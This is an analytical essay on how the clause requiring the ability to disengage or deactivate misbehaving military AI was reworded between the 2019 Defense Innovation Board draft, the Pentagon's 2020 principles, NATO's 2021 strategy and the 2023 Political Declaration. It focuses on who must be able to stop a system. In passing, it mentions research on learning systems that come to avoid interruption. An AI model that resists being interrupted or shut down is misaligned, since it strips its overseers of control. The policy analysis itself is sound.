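The department's "AI capabilities" probably means much the same as the board's "AI systems", which covered a simple monitor mounted beside the AI. The department's announcement doesn't define "capabilities", but military people tend to use the word for whatever it takes to do a job, which would include the monitor. An overly literal reader could still argue that the AI alone is the capability and must detect its own mistakes.

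"Consequences" covers more than "harm or disruption", so the duty as written is heavier, and the board's footnote on the meaning of "harm" is no longer needed. But the word is too broad, because it also includes good consequences. If the truck-counting drone happens to film a lost hiker and the footage helps a rescue team find him, that is an unintended consequence, and the principle, read literally, requires the drone to avoid it. Nobody would apply it that way, so engineers have to decide which consequences matter. The earlier wording at least made clear that they should focus on bad ones.

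The board's "or" in "human or automated" already let a contractor leave out the human switch, so cutting the phrase weakens the duty less than it may seem to. But a reader could also take the phrase to require both kinds of stop, and the 2020 wording doesn't support that reading. Cutting "escalatory or other" removes the mention of escalation, the one kind of misbehavior the board had named, but it doesn't narrow the reasons to stop a system, because "escalatory or other behavior" already covered any behavior.

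### Back to the draft

The department's disengagement clause is very close to the draft clause that the board had amended. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* quotes the draft wording on the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department's sentence ends with the same words, except that it omits "escalatory or other".

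This doesn't prove that the lawyers worked from the draft, because verbs were the obvious way to write the clause once "human or automated" was gone. But the new wording undid the amendment and brought back the draft's main defect, a verb without a clear subject, while removing the only words that specified who or what might stop a system.

The Pentagon made one small repair to the draft's wording. The draft used "the ability" once to cover both detecting and stopping, while the 2020 text repeats the phrase before "to disengage". This makes it a little easier to suppose that one thing detects the problem and another stops the system.

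### Shanahan's explanation

Shanahan told reporters that lawyers had made most of the changes so the language would suit the department, according to Navy Times. He said the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's recommendations and went beyond them in one respect. Under the traceable principle, the board wanted "technical experts" to understand the department's AI, and the department extended this to all "relevant personnel".

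That is an improvement if "relevant" includes the people who fly the drone and the officers who rely on its reports. But it doesn't make up for what the governable principle lost, because an operator might understand why the drone is counting boulders and still have no way to stop it.

The same round of editing changed other principles too, and some of those changes go beyond legal housekeeping:

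- Under the responsible principle, "human beings" became "DoD personnel", who must now exercise "care" as well as judgment. They remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, but the board's fourth item, "outcomes", is gone.
- Under the equitable principle, the department will "minimize" unintended bias, which the board had wanted it to "avoid". The board's reference to harm to persons is also gone.
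- Under the reliable principle, a well-defined "domain of use" became well-defined "uses", and "robustness" became "effectiveness".

The last of these edits matters for stopping a system. The truck-counting drone left its domain of use when it reached the snow, but its use is the same there as over sand unless someone includes the weather in the definition of that use. The board had used the word "human" twice, but with "human beings" gone, it doesn't appear anywhere in the five principles, though "personnel" still refers to people.

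The lawyers' role could easily explain the wording "The Department will". It explains the two deletions in the disengagement clause less well, and Shanahan applied it only to "most" of the differences. Navy Times pointed out that "human or automated" had disappeared and warned that such changes could be contentious, but it printed no answer from him about that phrase. DVIDS's *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) is a 46-minute video of the briefing. The motive for the deletions is unknown. Neither the department's press release nor the news coverage gives a reason for dropping either phrase, and Directive 3000.09 reproduces the principles from Secretary Esper's memorandum of 21 February 2020 without comment.

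### Who must be able to stop the system?

Journalists quoted the same words from the department's new clause but disagreed about who or what had the ability to disengage or deactivate. AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) attributed it to "the military", Klare's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (2020) to "human operators", and Navy Times to "AI systems".

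In the board's sentence, AI systems were the subject, so "while possessing the ability" referred to them. The department made itself the subject, which strengthened the duty but also made the phrase ambiguous, because "possessing" can now refer to either the department or its AI.

Grammatically, the department is the most likely subject of "possessing", just as the pilot does the talking in "The pilot will land the plane while talking to the tower". As in the draft, "deployed systems" also suggests a viewpoint outside the AI. Lloyd Austin, a later defense secretary who didn't write the clause but was in charge of applying it, spoke about the principles this way in July 2021. Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US to Responsible AI* (2021) quotes him promising that "we're going to" adjust, improve or even disable any AI system that misbehaves.

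This reading may require nothing of the drone itself, which fits badly with a sentence about how to "design and engineer" AI. If the department only has to have the ability somewhere outside the drone, it could keep a missile ready to shoot the drone down and count that as a way to deactivate it.

"Possessing" can be read as referring to the AI, because it is closer to "fulfill" than to "will design", and the AI is what fulfills its functions. It also referred to the AI in the board's version. But the phrase "deployed systems" counts against this reading. Taken literally, the reading would require a payroll program to be able to switch off other systems.

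Klare's reading, that a human operator disengages the system, makes the most practical sense. A department can act only through people, and the responsible principle holds its personnel answerable for how they use AI, which is hardly fair if they can't stop it. But the sentence doesn't mention an operator, and the department removed the word "human" from an earlier version. That isn't decisive, since it removed "automated" too. Still, the department can be explicit about operators, as in Directive 3000.09, which requires controls with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". That rule covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, so it doesn't apply to the unarmed drone or the payroll program.

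The choice of reading decides which drones a contractor may deliver:

| Who must be able to stop it | Drone with only an automatic cut-out | Drone with only an operator's switch |
|---|---|---|
| The department | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| The AI itself | Allowed | Ruled out |
| A human operator | Ruled out | Allowed |

The board's final text allowed both drones. The most sensible reading of the 2020 text probably does too, because the department must build in some means of stopping the system, and an automatic cut-out that it ordered and tested is one. The clause doesn't expressly require a human-operated stop. Even on Klare's reading, a contractor may add an automatic stop to the operator's switch.

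Shanahan's paraphrase was no more specific. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020) quotes him as saying "There has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. Michael McQuade had also not insisted on who or what should stop such a system.

Some newspapers reported a much stronger rule. The Washington Times (2020) described a "blanket policy" under which a human monitor can override the AI "at all times". The principle requires neither a human monitor nor a constant ability to override, and the board had deliberately avoided so strict a rule. Military Times' *The Pentagon promises to use artificial intelligence for good not evil* (2020) understated the clause as "back-up plans for shut down". The clause requires the ability to shut a system down, which a plan may not provide, since the plan for a drone with no off switch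 could be to wait until it runs out of fuel.

### Critics and the department's reply

Most people missed the deletions. A few days before the adoption, officials had told Defense One that the policy would follow the board's version closely, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the two lists "just about identical". Eric Schmidt, who had proposed the "human or automated" compromise, praised Esper in the department's press release and didn't mention that the department had removed it.

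Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She cited the word "appropriate" in the responsible principle as "open to a lot of interpretations", but the board had already used that word, so the Pentagon's lawyers did not introduce it. The governable principle would have been a better example, because the department removed wording that had settled a question the final version leaves open.

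The clause doesn't guarantee the human-operated off switch that Danny Hillis had wanted. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) therefore overstated the clause's effect, even while dismissing it as "little more than adding an off switch".

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, was more positive. She called adopting principles a good first step and thought that working on them had probably taught people inside the department a lot about the risks. In Defense One's *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI*, she recommended that the department publish how it reviews weapons with AI features, and its standards for holding individuals accountable when such weapons cause accidents. She also suggested that the United States commit to taking responsibility, as a state, for those accidents. Publishing the reviews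 would also help with an unclear clause, because outsiders could see whether the department was accepting drones that a human could not switch off.

Shanahan responded to criticism that the principles were vague by saying they were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and handcuff the military. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular kind of cut-out, but it doesn't justify leaving out who must be able to use it, because a requirement that a person can stop a drone won't go out of date when the drone's software does. He also said the department would have written principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry", though he acknowledged that they were helping it win back the industry's support.

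The department had little in place to implement the principles. Officials said it would not field capabilities that failed to meet them, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). But a subgroup of a steering committee still had to write the guidance, and the officials wouldn't name who was leading it. Shanahan wanted "non-obligatory language in contracts" that would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles, and said, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it."

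It is hard to see how the department could keep the promise that way. To refuse a system that isn't governable, it has to be able to test whether the system is, and a tester couldn't have told from the clause whether the drone with a cut-out but no switch passed. Klare reported that Shanahan called writing the principles "the easy part" and working out where to apply them the "real hard part". Shanahan made the same point years later in Sandhills Sentinel's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan on AI, the Pentagon & Why It Matters*, asking, "What does 'governable' mean in code?"

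## What did NATO add and soften in 2021?

NATO added a requirement for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and extended the principle to the people who use AI as well as those who build it. But it softened the disengagement clause. The Pentagon's 2020 text requires a way to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, while NATO's requires only a way to "take steps", with disengagement and deactivation as examples.

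The sentence that NATO published differs from the Department of Defense's in almost every phrase except the one on detection.

| Part of the principle | Department's text (2020) | NATO's text (2021) | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | "design and engineer" | "developed and used" | Extends it to users |
| Intended job | "to fulfill their intended functions" | "according to their intended functions" | Covers misuse, but is weaker on performance |
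| People | Nothing | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Adds to it, vaguely |
| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Same | None |
| Stopping | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | Weakens it |
| Systems covered | "deployed systems" | "systems" | Extends it to trials |

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Several allies share a headquarters where a program analyzes drone footage and recommends targets, and an officer decides which ones to attack. After a software update, the program starts misidentifying grain trucks as rocket launchers and recommending them as targets. It still finds tanks reliably, and the staff depend on the map it produces.

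### From builders to users

Suppose the program was built only to count vehicles, but an overworked staff began using it to choose targets. The Pentagon's governable principle doesn't cover this mistake, because it addresses how the department designs and engineers AI, and the engineers did their part. NATO's principle does cover it, because the staff aren't using the program according to its intended function. This is a real improvement, since a system can work as designed and still do harm when someone uses it for another purpose.

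The principle still covers design, though it no longer uses the word. NATO and its members commit to applying all six principles to AI applications "at the various stages of their lifecycles", which include design. *EDT and the Gender Perspective*, a one-page briefing by the office of NATO's gender adviser, describes the whole strategy as "centered on building responsible-by-design AI".

Dropping "fulfill" weakened NATO's version in one respect. A program that recommends grain trucks is still doing the kind of work its makers intended, but badly. The Pentagon's sentence plainly rules out such poor performance, while NATO leaves most of the problem to its separate reliability principle, which requires testing.

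NATO's phrase "will allow for" fixes an ambiguity in the Pentagon's "while possessing the ability", which could be read as requiring the targeting program to shut itself down. NATO's version only requires the AI application to make stopping possible, and it still doesn't specify who would stop it.

NATO also dropped the word "deployed", which matters less. If the grain trucks first appear during an exercise, before the program enters service, NATO's clause already applies and the Pentagon's arguably doesn't. That gives developers a reason to build and test the stopping mechanism early, although testers can usually shut down a prototype anyway.

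### What the headquarters could do about the trucks

The American and NATO texts both require the ability to intervene but don't oblige anyone to use it. An American officer who can switch the program off may instead do something milder, such as restore last month's version. The two texts lead to different results only when the program allows nothing but the milder remedy.

| The only remedy available | Department's text (2020) | NATO's text (2021) |
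|---|---|---|
| Switch the whole program off | Enough | Enough |
| Turn off its recommendations and keep the map | Enough | Enough |
| Hand the choice of targets to human analysts | Enough if the program stops recommending | Enough |
| Restrict the program to recommending tanks | Doubtful | Enough |
| Go back to the version before the update | Doubtful | Enough |
| Show a warning beside each recommendation | Not enough | Arguable |

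Handing the task to people usually satisfies the Pentagon's text too, because it disengages the program. The exception is when the program keeps producing recommendations and the analysts only check them. Restricting the program to tanks might also qualify under a generous reading, because it disengages the program from the part of the job it does badly.

Going back to an older version is harder to classify as deactivation, because it switches off the faulty software but leaves another version recommending targets. It also fixes the fault only if the update caused it. If the enemy has started disguising grain trucks as launchers, the old version may make the same mistake, and a headquarters with no other remedy would be unable to correct it.

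### Is "such as" a loophole?

NATO wrote "will" rather than "should", so a contractor's program must allow some kind of step when a system behaves in unintended ways. But the contractor could argue that a rollback button is enough by itself. That argument would be much harder to make under the Pentagon's text.

The case for NATO's wording is that some systems are dangerous to switch off. Hill, who was NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, wrote in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020) that people at NATO mostly discussed AI for intelligence and cyber defense, and discussed autonomous weapons much less often. One cyber use he described was software that patches networks and takes corrective action by itself. If such software began blocking an ally's legitimate messages during an attack, switching it off would let the attacker in. It would be better to let it keep suggesting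 fixes and have a person approve each one.

People may also act sooner if they can take milder steps. An officer who can stop the bad recommendations about the grain trucks only by losing the map too might put up with those recommendations for another day.

These are good reasons to build several remedies into a system, but not to make the off switch optional. The word "disengage" already covered the cyber case, since the software would stop acting autonomously but stay on. If NATO had written "steps, including disengagement and deactivation", it would have kept the flexibility and still required an off switch.

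Lawyers often interpret a general phrase by the examples that come with it. On that reading, steps "such as" disengagement should at least keep the faulty output from doing harm, and a warning label that an officer can ignore wouldn't qualify. But no court will rule on a sentence in a NATO strategy, so each ally can interpret it as it likes. The US-led Political Declaration used similar wording in its November 2023 text.

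### Did the human come back?

NATO's 2021 principles included the word "human," which the Pentagon had dropped from its five principles in 2020. NATO referred to "human-machine interaction" under governability and "clear human responsibility" under accountability.

This still falls short of the human-operated off switch that Danny Hillis wanted. NATO's principle lists interaction and stopping separately, without connecting them. An officer who reads the program's list of targets and clicks "accept" is interacting with it, whether or not the officer can turn it off.

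A stronger reading depends on the word "appropriate". If a program helps decide what to bomb, one could say that no interaction is appropriate unless a person can interrupt it. That would rule out a drone with an automatic cut-out but no operator's switch, which the Pentagon's text probably allows. An ally that already believes in human control will find this reading natural, but one that doesn't can reply that a start button and a screen are appropriate enough. Kaushik (2021), in *NATO Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, complained that "appropriate levels" and "appropriately understandable" needed explaining in two of the other principles, and "appropriate" needs explaining in this one too.

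NATO could have used firmer wording on human control. Hill listed the principles of France's military AI strategy, one of which was "sufficient human control". He also suggested that NATO's own work might draw out some commonly accepted principles: respect for international law, clear accountability and "the need to keep humans in the loop". In 2021 NATO adopted separate principles on law and accountability, but none that required keeping humans in the loop. The closest wording is "appropriate human-machine interaction".

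The phrase may have come from Geneva, where governments discussing autonomous weapons had adopted guiding principles in 2019 that also use the term "human-machine interaction". NATO says it drew on work in "applicable international fora", but doesn't name any. The phrase adds to the 2020 text because allies must now consider how people and the system work together, but it doesn't add Hillis's switch.

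### How thirty governments agreed on the text

In early 2020, NATO had no agreed policy on military AI. According to NATO (2021), its leaders had decided in London the previous December to focus on seven technologies, including AI. But the discussions Hill described were mostly informal workshops. He thought national strategies used the same words, though not necessarily with the same meanings, and doubted that governments would agree on how to apply their principles to a specific system.

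CEPA's *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability* argued that members might field AI systems that got in the way of joint operations unless NATO aligned their principles. In a shared headquarters, for example, two allies can't easily work from the same list of targets if one's rules let the staff keep using a faulty targeting program and the other's don't.

Edward Hunter Christie, a former deputy head of NATO's innovation unit, was the lead author of the alliance's 2020 white paper on AI and then the lead consultant on its AI strategy, according to a biography from the Aspen Institute (2021). By July 2021 NATO was finishing the strategy, with principles of responsible use "at the core". Defense ministers agreed to it on 21 October (NATO, 2021).

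David van Weel, NATO's official in charge of emerging security challenges, presented the strategy at a webinar in December. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 30 allies, including the United States, had signed on. Van Weel acknowledged that publicity was unusual for the alliance, saying, "We try to keep secrets a lot." Kaushik points out that NATO published only a summary of the strategy, so the full version may contain more detail on what "appropriate" means.

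NATO says only that it based the principles on "Allied approaches" and the work of those international forums. The magazine called them "similar" to the American ones, while OODA Loop's *NATO and US DoD AI Strategies Align with over 80 International Declarations* said NATO's framework "mirrors" US efforts. The wording falls somewhere between these two descriptions. NATO's governability principle repeats the Pentagon's phrase about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences word for word and, like the Pentagon's, omits "escalatory". NATO's other principles also contain two of the Pentagon's edits to the board's text, adding "care" to "judgment" and promising to "minimise" bias rather than avoid it.

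But two details match the board's 2019 text. NATO's reliability principle includes "robustness", which the Pentagon had replaced with "effectiveness", and its disengagement clause uses the nouns "disengagement or deactivation", where the Pentagon had used verbs. The nouns are weak evidence of borrowing, because NATO's phrase "steps, such as" needs nouns after it, and "robustness" is a common word in AI policy. Still, officials from partner countries had sat in the board's working group, so it wouldn't be surprising if NATO's drafters had consulted both American documents.

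Neither NATO's announcements nor van Weel's remarks explain why the drafters added human-machine interaction or turned stopping into an example. The most likely explanation is that NATO decides by consensus. Any of the 30 governments could have blocked a sentence it disliked, and France and the United States could both accept the word "appropriate" without settling how much control people should have. Van Weel was also wary of tight rules, saying "you don't want to over-regulate" before knowing that you can defend yourself within the regulations. His example was drone swarms that only AI can counter.

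### The missing certification standard

Van Weel told the webinar that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well." He planned a network of test centers alongside universities, where allies could have new AI checked against NATO's standards.

NATO first had to write the standards. In October 2022 NATO (2022) set out the role of a new Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert. One of the board's main jobs was to produce a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's summary of the board's founding calls this a "process standard", which usually means checking how developers work rather than what they deliver. Such a standard might cover whether the makers of the targeting program had thought about how to stop it, without requiring any particular switch.

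The review board's reach is limited. NATO's own bodies were to assess their AI projects themselves against the principles and comply with the standard once it came out. National governments "may choose" to use the board's tools. The targeting program would therefore have to meet the standard if NATO owned it, but not if an ally had brought it. Under its founding text, the board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

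Work on the standard began on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) said it would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", named governability first among them, and set a deadline of the end of 2023. This was the best chance to settle what counts as a "step" and which kinds of interaction are "appropriate", because an inspector with a checklist needs to know both.

NATO doesn't appear to have published the standard. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a slide presentation by one of the alliance's AI advisers, lists NATO's main policy milestones from 2021 to 2024, but not the standard. By then the board's task was to translate the principles into "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices". One of the challenges Nguyen listed for NATO was that AI was developing faster than the rules for it. The standard may exist as an internal document, which would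 fit the alliance's habits, but companies that want to sell to NATO can't design their products to meet it without seeing it.

Nikos Loutas, who leads NATO's data and AI policy, says in the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* that the board exists so that the principles aren't just theoretical, and that it provides guidance and sets limits. The board's founding text supports "guidance" better than "limits", at least for national governments.

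### The 2024 strategy and after

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of generative AI, but did not reword the governability principle or the other five. NATO's summary lists the six principles only by name and tells the alliance to adopt AI in accordance with them. It doesn't mention the review board or its certification standard, but it calls for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and for a baseline of good practice in testing and certification. This suggests that much of the work planned for 2023 remained to be done.

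The revision also exposed a weakness in the old sentence by distinguishing narrow AI, built for specific tasks, from newer models that can do many. "Intended functions" is easy to apply to a program built to recommend targets, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that a staff officer asks both to summarize a report and to rank targets, because almost anything could count as that model's intended function. The strategy lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that need attention, but doesn't explain what kind of interaction the principle requires.

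The 2021 wording was still in use in 2026. The NATO Innovation Fund, a venture fund that backs start-ups useful to the alliance, reprints the governability principle with "such as" intact in its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (June 2026). The strategy notes that the AI principles also apply to autonomous systems, a link NATO makes in its own plan for those systems. The fund uses its own framework to assess companies against the principles before investing and to review them every year. It describes NATO as still "building relevant frameworks".

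By then the American government had moved away from the consensus recorded in the text. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a November brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, says that competition with China led Washington to drop many of the concerns behind the alliance's AI strategy. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the agreed principles. If the headquarters buys its targeting program from an American company, it would now be wise to require the off switch in the contract.

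## How did the Political Declaration's wording change during 2023?

The United States issued the Political Declaration twice in 2023. The February text repeated the Pentagon's disengagement clause almost word for word. The November text replaced that clause with a call for "appropriate safeguards" and mentioned stopping a system only as an example. It also dropped a statement on human control over nuclear weapons. The United States revised the Declaration to win over other governments, none of which had publicly endorsed the February text. But the people involved don't appear to have explained publicly why the disengagement clause changed.

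### The clause in both texts

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprints all twelve of the February guidelines, and Japan's foreign ministry posted the full text of the November *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The table shows both clauses next to the Pentagon's.

| Part of the clause | Department's text (2020) | February text (2023) | November text (2023) |
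|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "The Department will" | "States should" | "States should" |
| Main duty | "design and engineer AI capabilities" | "design and engineer military AI capabilities" | "implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures" |
| Detection | "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Same | Same, but after "such as" |
| Stopping | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" | Same | "the ability to respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" |
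| Systems covered | "deployed systems" | Same | Same |
| Trigger | "unintended behavior" | Same | Same |

Most of the February edits adapted the wording for a wider audience. "Will" became "should" because the US government can give orders to its own Defense Department but not to other countries. The duty to make systems fulfill their intended functions moved to a separate guideline.

A smaller edit did affect the meaning. The Pentagon had written "while possessing the ability", which left it unclear whether the department or its AI must be able to stop a system. The February text has "so that they possess the ability", and "they" most naturally refers to the AI capabilities. Read literally, the new wording brings back the flaw in the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft, which ruled out a drone that only its operator could switch off. Probably no one at the State Department intended this.

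The February clause had two further sentences, under which states should implement "other appropriate safeguards" against "serious failures" and could borrow these from ordinary military equipment or from civilian AI. The word "other" meant that states should have these safeguards in addition to the ability to stop a system.

### An example inside an example

In November "other" disappeared, and the safeguards became the whole duty. The rest of the clause only illustrates them:

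- States should implement appropriate safeguards against failures.
- Examples of safeguards are the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond to unintended behavior.
- Examples of responses are disengaging and deactivating the system.

A government can therefore leave out an off switch and still claim to follow the text. It can provide a response short of stopping the system, such as alerting the operator, or choose different safeguards and provide no response at all. NATO's "such as" was less permissive, because the allies still promised some ability to take steps.

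The surveillance drone described earlier has an alarm, an activity log and a software fence, but no means of shutting down. A government that followed the February text would have sent it back to the contractor. The November wording supports the contractor's argument that the fence is a safeguard and the alarm is a response.

The rewrite improved the clause in some ways. The safeguards now cover all failures, not just "serious" ones. The clause also no longer specifies who or what must have the ability to deactivate a system, so an operator's radio switch plainly counts. Dropping "design and engineer" suits the many endorsing states that buy their military technology abroad, because they could add safeguards to systems they did not build.

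Both texts kept the phrase "deployed systems", which NATO had dropped, and the wording about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, which hadn't changed since 2020.

### How much work "appropriate" can do

The commentary by Steene and Jenks is the best guide to the November clause, since Steene helped develop the Declaration. They say that safeguards should be stricter when a failure could have more serious consequences. On this reading, a clerk who checks the totals could be enough for a payroll program, but a government could hardly justify an armed drone that no person or system can stop. This rule is sensible and may be better than the February text, under which both should have the same abilities.

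Other remarks in the commentary loosen the rule again. Steene and Jenks point out that safeguards can operate during a system's design or development as well as in operations. A government could take this to mean that careful work before delivery makes up for having no way to intervene afterwards.

Their one example of a safeguard is an AI-enabled system that monitors a space-launch vehicle and triggers its self-destruct mechanism. They favor it because it reacts much faster than people who monitor the launch and press the button themselves. So at least one of the people who worked on the text counts automated stopping as a safeguard, even though the word "automated" had been missing since 2020. A rocket veering toward a town is about the strongest case for automated stopping. The example doesn't show whether a slower system, such as a drone that circles all day, should also have a switch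 that a person can operate.

The commentary isn't an official interpretation, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate.

Summaries of the Declaration tend to be firmer than the clause itself. Steene and Jenks quote a description in which high-consequence applications are "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". That fits the February text, but the November text no longer requires it. The clause also doesn't mention humans or overrides, but other summaries do. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) describes the safeguards as including, if need be, "a kill switch so humans can shut it off". Palayer and Bruun (2025) list "human override capabilities" among the same safeguards in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace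 research institute SIPRI.

### The measures around the clause

The disengagement clause is paragraph J, the last of ten measures in the November text, and some of the other nine support it.

| November measure | Change since February | How it helps with stopping a system |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence AI (C) | No longer covers "all" such AI | An official can refuse to field a system that has no off switch |
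| Defense staff can audit how developers built the AI (F) | The methods must now be transparent too | Staff can find out why a system misbehaved |
| Users and those who approve use get training (G) | Now mentions automation bias | Operators learn when to doubt the machine |
| AI has explicit, well-defined uses (H) | None | Staff can tell which behavior is unintended |
| Testing continues throughout a system's life (I) | Sets a result for learning systems, not just a process | Testers can check that the off switch still works |

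Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much and agree with it without thinking. An operator with this bias may not press a working off switch, so adding a mention of the bias to the training measure improved the Declaration.

The testing measure became stricter between February and November, even though it gained the words "such as". In February, it called for AI that keeps learning to have a monitoring process to ensure that its "critical safety features" had not degraded. Under the November version, states should ensure that the features have not degraded, "through processes such as monitoring", so monitoring is now only one way to achieve the required result. An off switch is presumably a critical safety feature, so the measure covers the problem that Orseau and Armstrong studied, in which a learning system comes to avoid interruption, but it doesn't help with a drone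 that never had a switch.

The measure on care got weaker. The February text said personnel should exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The November text still calls for appropriate care but doesn't mention human judgment. It also drops the nuclear statement, so the word "human" doesn't appear in any of the ten measures. The word does appear in the introduction, which refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and the training measure still expects personnel to make "context-informed judgments".

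Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, compares the two versions and calls the changes he lists, apart from the nuclear one, "a step in the right direction or exceedingly minor". He doesn't mention the removal of the reference to human judgment, which doesn't easily fit either description. He doesn't discuss the disengagement clause either.

Governments struggle to agree on such phrases. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, where the chair had proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a compromise. Most states liked it, but in 2025 India and Israel still had reservations, and the United States denied that existing law required such control and judgment. The Declaration's drafters may have avoided a similar dispute by leaving the phrase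 out in 2023.

### Why Washington rewrote the text

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article that the American Journal of International Law put online on 30 October, reported that the United States had not yet announced any state's endorsement of the February text. Two days later, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Palayer and Bruun explain that limited support had prompted revisions meant to attract more of it.

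No change in wording would have satisfied some critics. The Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a binding treaty, objected to having a non-binding text at all. The journal article quotes a campaign official calling the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

Accounts of the negotiation give little detail. Steene and Jenks credit officials in the Defense and State departments "along with allies and partners". Depp attributes most of the changes to "haggling over individual words", and the text seems consistent with that. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten November measures, up from four of the twelve in February, and the word had probably eased agreement at NATO too. The measure on senior officials refers to "such weapon systems" although no weapon systems come before that phrase, which suggests that someone cut or moved earlier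 wording without correcting the rest of the sentence.

None of these accounts explains why the disengagement clause changed or identifies who asked for the change.

NATO's influence most likely explains the change. The declaration used the Pentagon's phrase, "deliberate steps", for states' efforts against unintended bias in February, and NATO's phrase, "proactive steps", in November. Depp thinks the new word stresses fixing bias before it appears, but the simpler explanation is that the drafters moved the American text toward language the allies had already accepted. They could have done the same with the wording on stopping a system, which NATO had turned into an example in 2021. The U.S. State Department's November announcement, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), names 45 countries that had joined the United States, 28 of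 them NATO members.

This evidence is circumstantial, and it accounts for only part of the change, because NATO hadn't made the ability to respond optional.

Two other edits changed what endorsing states were to do with the clause. In the February version, states were to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles, which they could write themselves. In the November version, they were to adopt and implement "these principles", meaning the Declaration's own, so every endorser has the same clause but no longer has a duty to publish.

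The drafters also removed a sentence from the February text that had states discuss how to apply the practices when they export military AI. The commitment to continued discussion is still among the closing commitments, so Depp is mistaken in writing that the new version abandoned it altogether. It's a pity they cut the part about exports, because a buyer can't easily add an off switch to a drone whose maker left it out.

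### The nuclear statement

Under the February text, states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a "cardinal proposal" of the Declaration.

The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in the same words in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Declaration would have extended the commitment to any other government that signed.

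The November text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, an omission that also matters for escalation. Depp attributes it to many signatories' reluctance to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so the explanation rests on one source. It is still plausible. Austria and Ireland, which both endorsed the November text, belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A government that thinks nobody may ever use such a weapon could see a rule about who should make the decision as a concession.

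But many governments evidently didn't share this objection, at least when the document wasn't a US one. In September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at a summit on military AI in Seoul, including its sentence on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that China refused to endorse the document mainly because of that language.

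### Who endorsed it, and who stayed out

Governments endorsed the November text quickly at first. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, as Vergun reported. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) put the number at 51 in January 2024. By March it was 54. Growth then slowed sharply, and Palayer and Bruun count 58 endorsers at the end of December 2024, the latest figure available.

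The Declaration's endorsers extend beyond NATO and include Bahrain, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Singapore. Breaking Defense noted in early 2024 that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India had not endorsed it, and Depp adds Israel and Pakistan. The armed forces that American troops are most likely to fight have therefore not accepted any version of the disengagement clause.

Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France had endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote in March 2024. The same three had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear weapons. Removing the nuclear statement therefore released none of them from that promise, and it attracted no other nuclear-armed country. It also left the United States without a standard, backed by dozens of governments, that it could have urged China and Russia to meet.

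### The Declaration under the Trump administration

In March 2024, 46 of the endorsing governments met near Washington with 14 observers to discuss how to put the measures into practice. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The governments set up three working groups, including one on training and documentation, led by Canada and Portugal, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias, led by Austria.

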